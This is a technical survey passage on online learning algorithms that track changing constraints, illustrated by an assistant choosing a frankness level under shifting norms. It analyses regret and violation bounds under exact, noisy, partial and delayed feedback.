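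Suppose an assistant has eleven levels of frankness, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and permanently rules out any level found to exceed the limit. If level 0 is always acceptable, the assistant breaches the limit at most ten times. But one strict round restricts it permanently. If the limit falls to 0.4 once and then returns to 0.7, the assistant still stays at 0.4 or below. If no level is acceptable in every round, the assistant eventually has none left to use.

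In the frankness example, level 0 is always acceptable because the only norm is a ceiling. Real norms often have a floor as well. If someone asks an assistant to check a wiring plan that could start a fire, saying nothing critical is itself a breach. Refusing to answer has the same problem. With a floor $b_t$ and a ceiling $c_t$, the constraint becomes

$$g_t(x) = \max\{x - c_t,\ b_t - x\}.$$

This is still convex, but one fixed level can now satisfy every round only if the highest floor is no higher than the lowest ceiling. Suppose professionals want frankness between 0.5 and 0.7, and beginners between 0.2 and 0.4. Every round has an acceptable action, but no single level suits both groups. Across one conversation with a professional and one with a beginner, any fixed level produces a total hard violation of at least 0.1.

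Taking context into account can make the assumption hold. *A Simple Reduction Scheme* compares the system with a fixed rule that maps circumstances to actions, rather than with a fixed action. "Use 0.3 with beginners and 0.6 with professionals" is such a rule, and it is acceptable to everyone as long as the assistant can tell the groups apart. Bechavod and colleagues likewise let decision makers keep a separate list of actions for each kind of round, but warn that these kinds can overlap. If staying under the limit in some rounds offsets exceeding it in others, an action can look acceptable for beginners as a whole while being much too blunt for beginners who are also children.

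When the norm itself changes unannounced, context does not help, and the speed of the change matters. Suppose the acceptable range is 0.2 wide and both ends fall by 0.0028 a year, the rate estimated earlier from ratings of arguing. Some fixed level then stays acceptable for about 70 years. If the range instead falls suddenly by 0.3, no level is acceptable both before and after the change. Common feasibility is therefore a reasonable assumption for slow drift in manners over the life of a product, but not for a norm that changes abruptly.

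Many guarantees require a stronger condition called strict feasibility, or Slater's condition, which holds when some fixed action $x$ stays inside every limit by a margin $\rho > 0$, so that $g_t(x) \le -\rho$ in every round. If the range of acceptable levels is 0.2 wide, the margin is at most 0.1, in the middle of the range. For a yes-or-no rule, such as never revealing a password, the margin depends on how the developer scores compliance. There is no margin if compliance scores 0. A score of −1 creates one, but any measure that lets compliance offset violations will then let the assistant make up for revealing one password by keeping another secret.

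### Limits that need hold only for a while

Bechavod, Lu and Roth (2025) point out in *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* that there may be no action that is acceptable in every round, even if each round has an acceptable one. They let the benchmark change its action, as in dynamic regret, and require each action to be acceptable only while the benchmark uses it. If the acceptable range is 0.5 to 0.7 for the first half of a run and 0.2 to 0.4 for the second, the benchmark can use 0.6 and then 0.3. Because it changes only once, a system could still hope to match it.

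Their results apply to any stretch of consecutive rounds during which some action stays acceptable. If that action stays acceptable by a margin of at least $L^{-1/4}$, the bounds on both regret and violation over a stretch of $L$ rounds are of order $\sqrt{L}$. Otherwise they are of order $L^{2/3}$. For a million rounds, these bounds are 1,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The required margin is 0.03 for a million rounds and 0.1 for 10,000. A range 0.2 wide allows a margin of at most 0.1, so it only just qualifies over 10,000 rounds, and over shorter stretches only the weaker bound applies.

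These results let restraint in some rounds offset violations in others, so they do not bound hard violation. But they hold at once for every stretch of rounds in which the norm stays the same, so an assistant cannot use restraint under a lenient norm to offset violations after the norm becomes stricter. If a stretch includes a change in the norm, one can split it at the change and add the bounds for the two parts.

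Si Salem compares the system with a benchmark that makes the best choice in each round, and that choice need only be acceptable in that round. But the analysis still assumes that one fixed choice, possibly a random mixture of actions, stays inside the limits by a margin in every round. An abrupt change in a norm with both a floor and a ceiling can break that assumption, even though the benchmark can adapt to the change.

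Even the round-by-round benchmark fails if a single round has no acceptable action. This happens when the professional and the beginner read the same answer, and one wants at least 0.5 while the other wants at most 0.4. The best the assistant can do is 0.45, which misses both limits by 0.05. Hard violation still measures the miss, but there is no acceptable action to compare the assistant's usefulness against.

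## Algorithms that follow a moving limit, and what they guarantee

Suppose an assistant learns the exact limit after every round. People rarely give such clear feedback, but by assuming it we can see how much of the difficulty comes from the norm changing alone.

### Keeping a safety margin

Suppose the limit on frankness falls by $d$ in every round. A follower, which plays the last known limit $c_{t-1}$, exceeds the new limit by $c_{t-1} - c_t = d$ each time, so its hard violation after $T$ rounds is $dT$. An assistant that plays $c_{t-1} - d$ instead matches the new limit and never breaks the norm. The distance $d$ it keeps from the last known limit is its safety margin.

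The margin costs usefulness whenever the limit does not fall. If the limit moves by at most $d$ per round in either direction, the assistant stays below it by

$$c_t - (c_{t-1} - d) = d + (c_t - c_{t-1}),$$

which is between 0 and $2d$. Suppose $d = 0.01$ and the limit falls from 0.7 to 0.4 over 30 rounds, then stays there for a thousand. The follower has a total excess of 0.3 and loses nothing afterwards. The assistant with the margin has no excess but gives up 0.01 in each of the thousand quiet rounds, or 10 in total. The margin is worth having only if people mind excess much more than restraint.

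The same idea works when behaviour has many dimensions. If no value of the constraint function changes by more than $d$ between rounds, any action with $g_{t-1}(x) \le -d$ also satisfies $g_t(x) \le 0$. At least one such action must exist in every round, but it can differ between rounds. For a norm with a floor and a ceiling, the acceptable range must be at least $2d$ wide.

*Safety in the Face of Adversity* (2025), by Hamoud and colleagues, addresses the general problem of achieving zero violation when constraints change slowly. In *Structure-Dependent Regret and Constraint Violation Bounds for Online Convex Optimization*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that this method achieves zero violation when constraints change smoothly, but they list no regret bound for it. In the frankness example, the corresponding loss is up to $2d$ per round.

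A margin has to cover the largest change in any one round. If the limit drops by 0.3 at once, a margin of 0.01 still leaves an excess of 0.29.

### When nobody knows how fast the limit moves

Without a known $d$, the assistant can still use the latest limit. It takes a gradient step to become more useful, then moves to the nearest action that was acceptable in the round just finished:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{F}_t}\left[x_t - \eta \nabla f_t(x_t)\right], \qquad \mathcal{F}_t = \{x \in \mathcal{X} : g_t(x) \le 0\}.$$

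The new action satisfies $g_t$, so it can break the next constraint only by as much as the constraint has changed:

$$g_{t+1}(x_{t+1}) \le \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}} |g_{t+1}(x) - g_t(x)|.$$

The total hard violation over all rounds is at most $GD + V_T$, where $V_T$ is now the total change in the constraint functions and $GD$ accounts for the first round. The earlier bound on the dynamic regret of gradient descent still holds because any benchmark action that is acceptable in round $t$ lies in $\mathcal{F}_t$, so the projection never moves the system further from it.

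Wang, Yan and Liu (2024), in *Doubly-Bounded Queue for Constrained Online Learning*, prove a bound of the same kind for a method that penalises excess instead of projecting. The method keeps a score for each constraint, which researchers call a virtual queue:

$$Q_t = \max\{(1-\kappa)\,Q_{t-1} + \max\{0, g_t(x_t)\},\ \gamma\}.$$

The score rises with each violation. The factor $1-\kappa$ discounts old violations, which keeps the score below a ceiling, while the floor $\gamma$ prevents the penalty from fading during a long period without violations. The algorithm chooses the next action to minimise the sum of an estimate of the loss, the squared distance from the previous action, and the score multiplied by the excess under the last known constraint.

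With a floor proportional to $T$, the hard violation is at most a constant times $V_T$, plus another constant. Dynamic regret is of order $\sqrt{T(1+P_T)}$, and the proof does not need strict feasibility. If the constraints change by a total of $V_T = 10$ over a million rounds, the violation bound is of order 10, whereas a bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ would be about 1,000. But if the limit on frankness alternates between 0.7 and 0.4 every round, $V_T$ is about 300,000 and the guarantee is nearly worthless.

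In Wang and colleagues' experiment with changing constraints, their method reduced constraint violation by over 40% compared with an earlier one, with no increase in loss. This is encouraging, but the experiment does not test the case that the theorem covers best, because it draws new constraints at random in every round and $V_T$ therefore grows in proportion to $T$.

### Making past violations count

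A limit that jumps around can still leave some action acceptable in every round. In the alternating example, any level up to 0.4 is always acceptable. A system can find such actions by counting past violations against similar behaviour later. Abhishek Sinha and Rahul Vaze introduced a simple way to do this in 2024, but their method requires the number of rounds to be set in advance. Sarkar and Sinha removed that requirement, which matters for an assistant with no planned retirement date.

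Their version does the following after each round:

1. It divides the loss and the constraint by $2GD$ and replaces negative constraint values with zero. Call the results $\tilde f_t$ and $\tilde g_t$. Because of the zeros, restraint in one round cannot offset excess in another.
2. It updates a running total of the excess, $Q_t$. To do so, it multiplies the previous total by the factor $\lambda_{t-1}/\lambda_t$ and adds the latest scaled excess.
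3. It computes a weight that grows exponentially with this total, $w_t = \lambda_t e^{\lambda_t Q_t}$.
4. It forms the combined loss $\tilde f_t(x) + w_t\, \tilde g_t(x)$.
5. It takes a gradient step on the combined loss. The step size is $D/\sqrt{2S_t}$, where $S_t$ is the sum of the squared slopes so far, so steps shrink after steep rounds.

The number $\lambda_t$ sets how strongly the weight responds to the total, and it falls slightly faster than $1/\sqrt{t}$:

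$$\lambda_t = \frac{1}{4\sqrt{t}\,\sqrt{\log t + 1}\,\big(\log(\log t + 1) + 1\big)}.$$

As $\lambda_t$ falls, the factor $\lambda_{t-1}/\lambda_t$ in step 2 scales up the old total, so past violations keep their influence on the exponential.

One inequality limits both regret and violation. Let $\Phi_t = e^{\lambda_t Q_t} - 1$, which is zero until the first violation. Because the exponential is convex, $\Phi_t$ rises by at most $w_t\,\tilde g_t(x_t)$ in each round, which is exactly the penalty in the combined loss. A benchmark that is acceptable in every round never pays a penalty. Adding up the rounds therefore gives

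$$\Phi_t + \text{regret}_t \le \text{regret on the combined losses}.$$

Gradient descent keeps the right-hand side small as long as the slopes are not too steep. The slopes depend on the weights, and Sarkar and Sinha choose $\lambda_t$ so that the weights add at most half of $\Phi_t$, plus a constant. What remains is

$$\text{regret}_t + \tfrac12 \Phi_t \le \sqrt{t} + \tfrac12.$$

Since $\Phi_t$ is never negative, regret is at most about $\sqrt{t}$. For violation, the key fact is that the scaled regret can't fall below $-t/2$, because no action is that much better than the benchmark. $\Phi_t$ is therefore at most about $t + 2\sqrt{t}$. An exponential reaches that size only when $\lambda_t Q_t$ is about $\log t$, so $Q_t$ cannot exceed roughly $\sqrt{t}$ times some logarithms. In the original units, the bounds are

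$$\text{regret}_t \le 2GD(\sqrt{t} + 1),$$

$$\text{hard violation}_t \le 8GD\sqrt{t}\,\sqrt{\log t + 1}\,\big(\log(\log t + 1) + 1\big)\log 4t.$$

The two bounds hold after every round and however the limits change, provided that common feasibility holds.

### Four million rounds

The logarithms and constants in the second bound matter a great deal for an assistant. With $G = D = 1$, the violation in one round is at most 1, so the total after $t$ rounds is at most $t$, and a bound above $t$ gives no information. The next table divides both bounds by the number of rounds.

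| Rounds | Average regret at most | Average violation at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.2 % | 173% (no guarantee) |
| 4.1 million | 0.1% | 100% |
| 100 million | 0.02% | 28% |
| 10 billion | 0.002% | 4% |

The violation bound becomes informative only after about four million rounds, even if the norm never changes. An assistant with a million conversations a day reaches that point in four days, but one with a thousand a day takes 11 years.

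The algorithm can actually start this slowly. Suppose the limit on frankness stays at 0.6. Above the limit, extra frankness reduces the loss by as much as it increases the excess, so reducing frankness lowers the combined loss only once the weight on the excess exceeds 1. With the published settings, the assistant reaches full frankness in round 3 and stays there, 0.4 above the limit, for about 2.2 million rounds before the weight passes 1. Its regret is negative throughout, because it is more useful than any assistant that respects the limit. A follower with the same feedback would play 0.6.

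Developers could multiply the constraint function by a large constant to make the penalty take effect sooner, but this increases $G$ and therefore the regret bound. However, Sarkar and Sinha found that their method worked well in a simulation of only 1,600 rounds, choosing routes through a network of 191 nodes with less regret and less violation than a version that restarts whenever its planned number of rounds runs out. How well the method works in practice therefore depends on the problem and its settings, and the general bound is little help in predicting it.

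### Competing with a benchmark that moves

If a norm has both a floor and a ceiling and moves far enough, no single action is acceptable in every round, so common feasibility fails. Sarkar and Sinha therefore also compare their method with the best acceptable action in each round. Their bound on regret then has order $\sqrt{(1+P_t)\,t}$, where $P_t$ is the path length, the total distance the best action moves. Their bound on hard violation has the same order up to logarithmic factors. If the best action moves ten times by 0.3 each time, the path length is 3 and both bounds are roughly twice what they would be if it never moved.

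To set its step size and $\lambda_t$, the method needs the path length so far. After each round, it has to solve

$$\min_{x \in \mathcal{X}} f_t(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_t(x) \le 0$$

and measure how far the solution has moved. In the frankness example the solution is just $c_t$. If the action describes many aspects of an assistant's behaviour, solving this problem after every conversation could be expensive.

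Slow drift barely affects the bound, and the constants and logarithms in the bound are a far bigger obstacle. At the rate estimated from ratings of arguing, the limit moves by 0.028 in ten years, which raises $\sqrt{1+P_t}$ by 1.4%.

Some changes are predictable, such as a regulation with a published starting date. *An Optimistic Algorithm for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Lekeufack and Jordan, 2024) adds forecasts to the penalty method. Before each round, the system predicts the slopes of the next loss and the next constraint. Let $\mathcal{E}_T$ be the sum of squared errors in the predicted slopes of the constraint, whose negative values are again set to zero. Hard violation then has order $\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_T}\,\log T$ against a fixed benchmark, and a moving benchmark multiplies this by $\sqrt{P_T}$.

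In the frankness example, the excess has slope 1 above the limit and slope 0 below it, so a forecast is wrong only if it puts the assistant on the wrong side of the limit. If that happens in 1% of a million rounds, $\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_T}$ is 100 instead of 1,000. If the forecasts are useless, the bound has the usual order of $\sqrt{T}\log T$.

### Smooth change, cycles and a few switches

Liu and colleagues derive separate bounds for three regular patterns of change. Their algorithm keeps a price $\mu_t$ on excess and updates it by

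$$\mu_{t+1} = \max\{0,\ \mu_t + \beta_t\, g_t(x_t)\}.$$

The algorithm raises a penalty weight after a violation and lowers it when the system stays within the limit. This weight multiplies the slope of the constraint in the next gradient step. The algorithm adapts $\beta_t$ to the recent speed of change and resets the weight to zero after an abrupt switch. If the limits repeat in a cycle, it moves the weight towards its past average for the same point in the cycle.

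In the bounds below, $\delta$ is the largest change in the constraint between two rounds, $P$ is the length of a cycle in rounds, and $K$ is the number of switches. The bounds omit constants.

| Pattern | Regret | Hard violation |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth change | $\sqrt{T} + T\delta$ | $\sqrt{T\delta} + T\delta$ |
| Cycle | $\sqrt{T} + T\delta$ | $\frac{T}{P}\big(\sqrt{P\delta} + P\delta + \log\frac{T}{P}\big)$ |
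| Few switches | $\sqrt{KT} + K\log T$ | $\sqrt{KT}$ |

These results are weaker than they look. They assume strict feasibility with a margin $\xi$, and their violation bounds grow with $1/\xi$ and their regret bounds with $1/\xi^2$. An acceptable range 0.2 wide allows a margin of at most 0.1, which multiplies the violation bounds by at least 10 and the regret bounds by at least 100. Liu and colleagues also mainly compare their violation bound with an older one of order $T^{3/4}$, although the penalty method already achieves $\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors without strict feasibility. For smooth change, their proof leaves a term of order $T^{3/4}$ in the regret bound that their theorem omits.

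If the limit changes in a cycle of fixed length, the violation bound grows in proportion to $T$, so it doesn't guarantee that the average violation will approach zero. For example, if people accept less frankness on working days, an assistant would do better to treat the day of the week as known context and use a different limit for each day.

With exact feedback, a system can do better than the $\sqrt{KT}$ bound when the norm switches only a few times. If it always moves to an action that was acceptable under the last known limit, it can break the norm only in the first round and at each of the $K$ switches. Its hard violation is at most $GD(K+1)$, which is 11 for ten switches when $G = D = 1$. For ten switches over a million rounds, $\sqrt{KT}$ is about 3,200. Liu and colleagues state that no algorithm can improve on the order of $\sqrt{KT}$, but this rule does.

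The experiments cover simulated problems, electricity use and road traffic. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, the algorithm had 53% to 69% less violation than a similar method with a fixed $\beta$. With real data from an electricity transformer and eight simulated maintenance periods, the reduction was only 9%. A second method violated the limits far more but had lower losses, so part of the algorithm's reduction in violation came from accepting higher losses.

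Earlier proofs assume strict feasibility for convenience, but norms may not satisfy it. Newer methods do not need this assumption. In *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, Yu, Lee and Lee (2026) subtract a correction from the running total in each round to stop the total from growing out of control. When limits change arbitrarily, their method has regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ and hard violation of order $\sqrt{T}\log T$.

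Yu and colleagues also cover random limits drawn from one fixed distribution, where the benchmark has to be acceptable only on average. Suppose 80% of users accept frankness up to 0.7 and 20% only up to 0.4. A benchmark that must suit everyone is 0.4, while one that must suit people on average is 0.64. The second is much more useful, but it exceeds the stricter users' limit by 0.24. The guarantee doesn't protect those users, because it bounds a total in which staying below some limits offsets exceeding others. A fixed distribution also doesn't describe a norm that drifts.

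### Never relaxing a limit

Much of the progress in 2026 concerns a stricter strategy, in which the system obeys every limit it has encountered so far. After each gradient step, it moves to the nearest action in

$$\mathcal{S}_t = \{x \in \mathcal{X} : g_1(x) \le 0, \dots, g_t(x) \le 0\}.$$

This set can only shrink. In one dimension, it is an interval of length at most $D$. Whenever a new limit leaves the current action a distance $p$ outside, the interval loses at least $p$ of its length. These distances add up to at most $D$, so the total violation is at most $GD$, however long the run.

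Two dimensions are harder, because a new limit can cut off a corner without shortening the region much. *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) shows that in two dimensions the strategy above keeps violation to at most $4GD\,T^{1/3}$, which is 400 over a million rounds when $G = D = 1$. This result disproved, for two dimensions, a belief widely held among researchers that no algorithm could keep regret to order $\sqrt{T}$ and still bring violation below that order.

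Their proof follows both the area and the perimeter of the region. Suppose a new limit leaves the action a distance $p$ outside, and let $w$ be the width of the old region along the cut. The region loses at least a triangle of area $pw/2$, and its perimeter shrinks by at least

$$\sqrt{p^2 + \tfrac{w^2}{4}} - \tfrac{w}{2}.$$

If the cut is narrow, with $w \le p$, the perimeter shrinks by at least $p/2$, which can't happen often. If the cut is wide, the perimeter hardly changes but the area falls, and the product of the two losses is at least $p^3/4$. Area and perimeter are both finite, so over $T$ equal cuts, the average loss per cut is at most of order $1/T$ for each. So $p^3$ is at most of order $1/T^2$, and the $T$ distances add up to at most order $T^{1/3}$.

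Balasundaram and colleagues conjectured that the true violation in two dimensions stays below a constant. Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze's *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (2026) refutes this. In $n$ dimensions, an opponent can force this strategy to a violation of order

$$T^{(n-1)/(2n)}.$$

That is $T^{1/4}$ in two dimensions and approaches $\sqrt{T}$ as the number of dimensions grows. The result covers only this strategy, and another algorithm might do better, but it suggests that the gains seen in low dimensions will be small for a system whose behaviour varies in many ways.

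*Nested Convex-Body Chasing for Online Optimization with Evolving Feasible Sets* (Sarkar and Chakrabartty, 2026) removes the logarithmic factors from the earlier bounds, achieving order $\sqrt{T}$ for both regret and violation in any number of dimensions. Its system finds an action that satisfies all limits so far and plays it in the next round. That action can violate the new limit by at most $G$ times the distance to the next acceptable action, so the system needs to move as little as possible between acceptable actions. If the losses are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at some minimum rate everywhere, both bounds fall to order $\log T$.

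An earlier 2026 proof gave the same dependence on $T$, but its constant could grow like $n^{n/2}$ with the number of dimensions $n$. Sarkar and Chakrabartty reduce this to order $\sqrt{n\log(1+n)}$. For ten dimensions, the first expression is 100,000 and the second is about 5. Their method requires a harder computation in each round because it has to find exact minimisers within the current set.

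An assistant that never relaxes a limit works well only if the norm never becomes more permissive. The next table compares this assistant with the follower over a million rounds. Both start at a limit of 0.7. Lost usefulness measures the frankness that people would have accepted but the assistant withheld.

| How the limit moves | Follower: excess | Follower: lost usefulness | Never relaxes: excess | Never relaxes: lost usefulness |
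|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls steadily to 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Falls to 0.4 for one round halfway | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 150,000 |
| Alternates between 0.7 and 0.4 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 0.3 | 150,000 |

The 150,000 in the second row is not a failure under the regret bounds, because the one strict round also holds the benchmark at 0.4. Surveys have found that crying in public and listening to headphones became more acceptable over twenty years. An assistant that never relaxed a limit would fall further and further behind those norms.

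### The cost of steady drift

If the limit keeps moving by about $d$ per round, both the path length and the total change in the constraints are $dT$. None of the bounds then promises that average errors vanish:

| Method | Average violation | Average cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Safety margin of $d$ | 0 | At most $2d$ |
| Following the last known limit | At most $d$ | At most $d$ |
| Penalty method, moving benchmark | Order $\sqrt{d}$, with logarithms | Order $\sqrt{d}$ |

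For small $d$, the two simplest methods have by far the best guarantees. If $d$ is 0.00001, its square root is about 0.003, over 300 times as large. The penalty method's guarantee covers losses and constraints that change in arbitrary ways, while the guarantees in the first two rows assume the simple form of the frankness example, where the last limit directly gives the most useful acceptable action.

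No better algorithm could remove the remaining cost. Suppose a coin toss moves the limit up or down by $d$ in each round, and the assistant plays $c_{t-1} + z$, where $z$ is between $-d$ and $d$. If the limit rises, the assistant loses $d - z$ in usefulness. If it falls, the assistant exceeds it by $d + z$. The expected total of the two errors is

$$\tfrac12(d - z) + \tfrac12(d + z) = d,$$

whatever the choice of $z$. A larger margin turns excess into lost usefulness but does not reduce the sum, and a $z$ outside this range only increases it.

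For everyday manners, the margin needed to cover drift is tiny. At the rate estimated for arguing, an assistant that has a thousand conversations a day would see the limit drift by about 0.000000008 per conversation. Even if it learned the limit only once a year, a margin of 0.0028 would be enough. Protecting against a sudden drop of 0.3 requires a much larger margin. At a limit of 0.6, the assistant would have to stay at 0.3 in every round, giving up half its usefulness even if the drop never happens.

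## When feedback about the norm is noisy, partial or late

An assistant can follow a moving limit closely if it learns after every round exactly where the limit was. In practice, it gets a sharp reply, a thumbs-up or, far more often, nothing. A sharp reply may reflect the user's bad day as much as the assistant's comment. It also applies only to the comment the assistant made, and it may arrive a week later.

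### Two worlds that produce the same reports

Aggarwal studies reports that are right on average but can be wrong in any one round, and proves that no algorithm can then keep both regret and hard violation low. The proof compares two worlds. In the frankness example, they look like this:

- With unreliable reports, the limit always stays at 0.5. A coin toss in each round makes the report of the constraint value too high or too low by $s$.
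- With a jumping limit, every report is exact. A coin toss in each round puts the limit at $0.5 - s$ or $0.5 + s$.

Suppose $s$ is 0.3 and the assistant plays 0.5. In both worlds, half the reports put the assistant 0.3 above the limit and half put it 0.3 below. If the reports are unreliable, the assistant is exactly at the limit and has offended nobody, but if the limit is jumping, it has overstepped by 0.3 with half its users.

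The same holds at any level $x$. The report is $x - 0.5 + s$ or $x - 0.5 - s$ with equal probability in both worlds, so it doesn't reveal which world the assistant is in. The assistant therefore behaves the same way in both, whatever rule it follows, and a longer run doesn't help. The next table shows the loss from three fixed levels when $s$ is 0.3.

| Frankness | Unreliable reports: usefulness lost per round | Jumping limit: average excess per round |
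|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |

The best compromise is 0.4, which still costs 0.1 per round in either world. Varying the level from round to round does no better. Let $y = x - 0.5$. With unreliable reports, the regret in that round is $-y$. With a jumping limit, the expected excess is half of $\max\{0, y-s\} + \max\{0, y+s\}$. The regret plus twice the excess is therefore

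$$-y + \max\{0, y-s\} + \max\{0, y+s\} = \max\{s, |y|\} \ge s.$$

Over $T$ rounds, the regret in one world plus twice the hard violation in the other comes to at least $sT$. If both were below $sT/3$, the sum would be too small, so at least one of them must reach

$$\frac{sT}{3}, \qquad s \le \tfrac12.$$

The cap on $s$ keeps the jumping limit between 0 and 1. With $s = 0.3$ and a million rounds, the assistant must lose at least 100,000 in usefulness in one world or overstep by a total of at least 100,000 in the other. With exact reports, both totals can be on the order of 1,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

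The coin never changes in this example, so nothing drifts, and complete restraint is acceptable in every round of both worlds. The failure comes from the noise alone. Real users probably combine the two worlds: they differ in what they accept, and they also contradict themselves, as the participants in the kidney study did.

The proof allows only one report per round. If the assistant could ask twice about the same comment, two unreliable reports with independent errors would disagree half the time, while two accurate reports about a jumping limit would always agree. If users don't just repeat their first answer from memory, a few repeated questions could therefore distinguish unreliable reports from a jumping limit, which a million separate conversations cannot do.

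### Knowing how large the errors are

The two worlds look alike only because the reports are noisier in one than in the other. A developer who knows how the errors are distributed can attribute any variation beyond those errors to the limit. Aggarwal therefore also considers normally distributed errors with a known standard deviation $\sigma$.

A difficulty remains even then. The highest level that is always acceptable depends on the lowest limit that ever occurs, and the average limit gives little information about that. Two patterns of limits can have the same average, the same variance and many other features in common, yet differ in their lowest value. Normal errors blur the reports enough to make such patterns hard to distinguish. The larger of regret and hard violation must then grow at least in proportion to

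$$\min\{\sigma, 1\}\; T \left(\frac{\log\log T}{\log T}\right)^2.$$

This expression divided by $T$ goes to zero, but slowly. It falls by about 40% between a million and a billion rounds, whereas an average error of order $1/\sqrt{T}$ falls by 97%.

The result is much less alarming once the constants are included. With $\sigma = 0.3$ and a million rounds, the proven minimum total is only about 66, compared with 100,000 when the distribution is unknown. Measuring how inconsistent people are therefore removes the worst proven obstacle. However, the proof doesn't show that any algorithm can achieve a total that low.

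### A budget survives the noise

Noise does much less damage if staying under the limit in some rounds can offset exceeding it in others, because random errors then cancel too. After a million rounds, the assistant that plays 0.5 while the limit jumps between 0.2 and 0.8 has a hard violation of about 150,000, but its budget violation is typically a few hundred.

Aggarwal's algorithm, called LEDGER, makes use of this. It keeps a running balance of the reported excess,

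$$Q_t = \max\{0,\ Q_{t-1} + \bar v_t - r_t\},$$

where $\bar v_t$ is the latest report and $r_t$ a small deduction. LEDGER trims extreme reports first, so that one wild report cannot dominate the balance. It then takes a gradient step that weighs the constraint by $\alpha(e^{\alpha Q} - 1)$, where $Q$ is the balance from before the latest report and $\alpha$ is a small number fixed in advance. The weight is zero when the balance is zero and rises steeply as the balance grows.

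The penalty methods designed for exact feedback differ in one important step, since they replace negative constraint values with zero before adding them up. With noisy reports, that step invents violations. Suppose an assistant sits exactly at the limit and the errors are normal with $\sigma = 0.3$. The positive errors alone average

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.12$$

per round. The method would record an excess of 120,000 over a million rounds without a single real breach, and would push the assistant to hold back more and more. LEDGER lets positive and negative errors cancel.

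Over $T$ rounds, LEDGER's expected regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ and its expected budget violation is of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$. It doesn't need strict feasibility. With $G = D = 1$, $\sigma = 0.3$ and a million rounds, the per-round bounds are about 0.4% for regret and 11% for budget violation. After a hundred million rounds, the bound on budget violation falls to 1.3%.

The extra logarithm is the price of noise, and trying to avoid it is expensive. If an algorithm guarantees an expected budget violation of at most $B$, its regret in the worst case is at least

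$$\frac{T}{4}\exp\left(-\frac{4B^2}{\sigma^2 T}\right).$$

Over a million rounds with $\sigma = 0.3$, capping the budget violation at 300 forces a regret of about 4,600, and lowering the cap to 200 raises that to about 42,000. Under the stricter cap, an algorithm has to hold back before it has enough reports to determine whether holding back is necessary.

An assistant can therefore keep to a quota of interruptions even if users report their annoyance inconsistently. The result doesn't guarantee the same for frankness, where the relevant measure is hard violation.

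### Learning only about the action taken

In the frankness example, one exact report is enough to reveal the limit, because the constraint is always $x - c_t$. Many choices don't lie on a scale like that. If an assistant can open with a joke, an apology or a question and picks the joke, it learns how the joke was received but nothing about the other two. Mathematicians call such problems multi-armed bandits, after slot machines, because a gambler learns what a machine pays only by playing it.

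Si Salem's algorithm for bandits with changing constraints, BCOMD, keeps a probability for each action. In outline, each round runs as follows:

1. It draws an action $a_t$ at random from these probabilities and learns the loss and the constraint value of that action only.
2. It divides both numbers by the probability of the action, and enters zero for all the others. An action with probability 0.1 thus counts tenfold in the one round in ten when it comes up, which makes the estimates right on average.
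3. It adds the estimated loss to the estimated constraint value multiplied by a penalty weight $\lambda_t$.
4. It lowers the probability of actions with a high combined estimate and rescales the rest, but lets no probability fall below a floor of order $1/\sqrt{T}$.
5. It updates the penalty weight to $\lambda_{t+1} = \max\{0,\ \lambda_t + \mu\, g_t(a_t)\}$, where $\mu$ is a small step size.

The floor keeps the estimates from becoming huge when step 2 divides by a tiny probability. It also lets the system discover that a once unacceptable action has become acceptable. But to do so, the system has to try the action, about a thousand times in a million rounds, ignoring constants. A developer might accept that for ill-judged jokes but not for disclosing medical records.

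If the system knows the path length $P_T$ and the variation budget $V_T$ in advance, its dynamic regret has order

$$\min\left\{\sqrt{P_T T},\ V_T^{1/3}T^{2/3}\right\}$$

and its violation has order $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithms. With a path length of 10 over a million rounds, the first term is about 3,200. For a system that doesn't know how much the norm will move, Si Salem runs several copies of the algorithm with different settings. The violation keeps the same order, but the regret bound grows faster. Its first term now contains $T^{2/3}$ instead of $\sqrt{T}$, and its second $T^{7/9}$ instead of $T^{2/3}$. In the same example, the first term becomes ten times as large, about 32,000.

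The violation in these results is the expected value of $\sum_t g_t(a_t)$, so a comment 0.3 below the limit cancels one 0.3 above it. The proof uses this sum because step 5 changes $\lambda$ by at least $\mu\, g_t(a_t)$ every round. The sum therefore can't exceed $\lambda_{T+1}/\mu$, and the proof only needs to show that $\lambda$ stays bounded. But $\lambda$ falls again whenever a comment is below the limit, so it can end low after any number of breaches, as long as enough milder comments follow them.

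Keeping $\lambda$ bounded requires strict feasibility, and the constants in the proof grow as the margin shrinks. With eleven levels of frankness and a margin of 0.1, the proof multiplies $\sqrt{T}$ by more than 170 million, so the guarantee on violation is vacuous for any realistic number of conversations. The evidence that the method works in practice comes from a simulation with 25 actions, noisy values and six shifts in the costs and constraints. The method had lower costs and less violation than an earlier one, using settings that Si Salem had tuned to the simulation.

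### Feedback that arrives late

People may complain days after a conversation, and by then the assistant has talked to many others. Let $m$ be the number of rounds by which feedback is late. An assistant with a safety margin must then choose $x_t$ on the basis of $c_{t-1-m}$ instead of $c_{t-1}$. If the limit moves by at most $d$ per round, it may have fallen by $(m+1)d$ since then, so the margin has to be

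$$(m+1)\,d,$$

and the assistant gives up as much as $2(m+1)d$ in usefulness. Suppose the assistant sets its frankness once a day and the limit can fall by 0.01 a day. A margin of 0.01 is enough if the assistant learns each day's limit before the next day begins. If it learns the limit a week later than that, the margin has to be 0.08.

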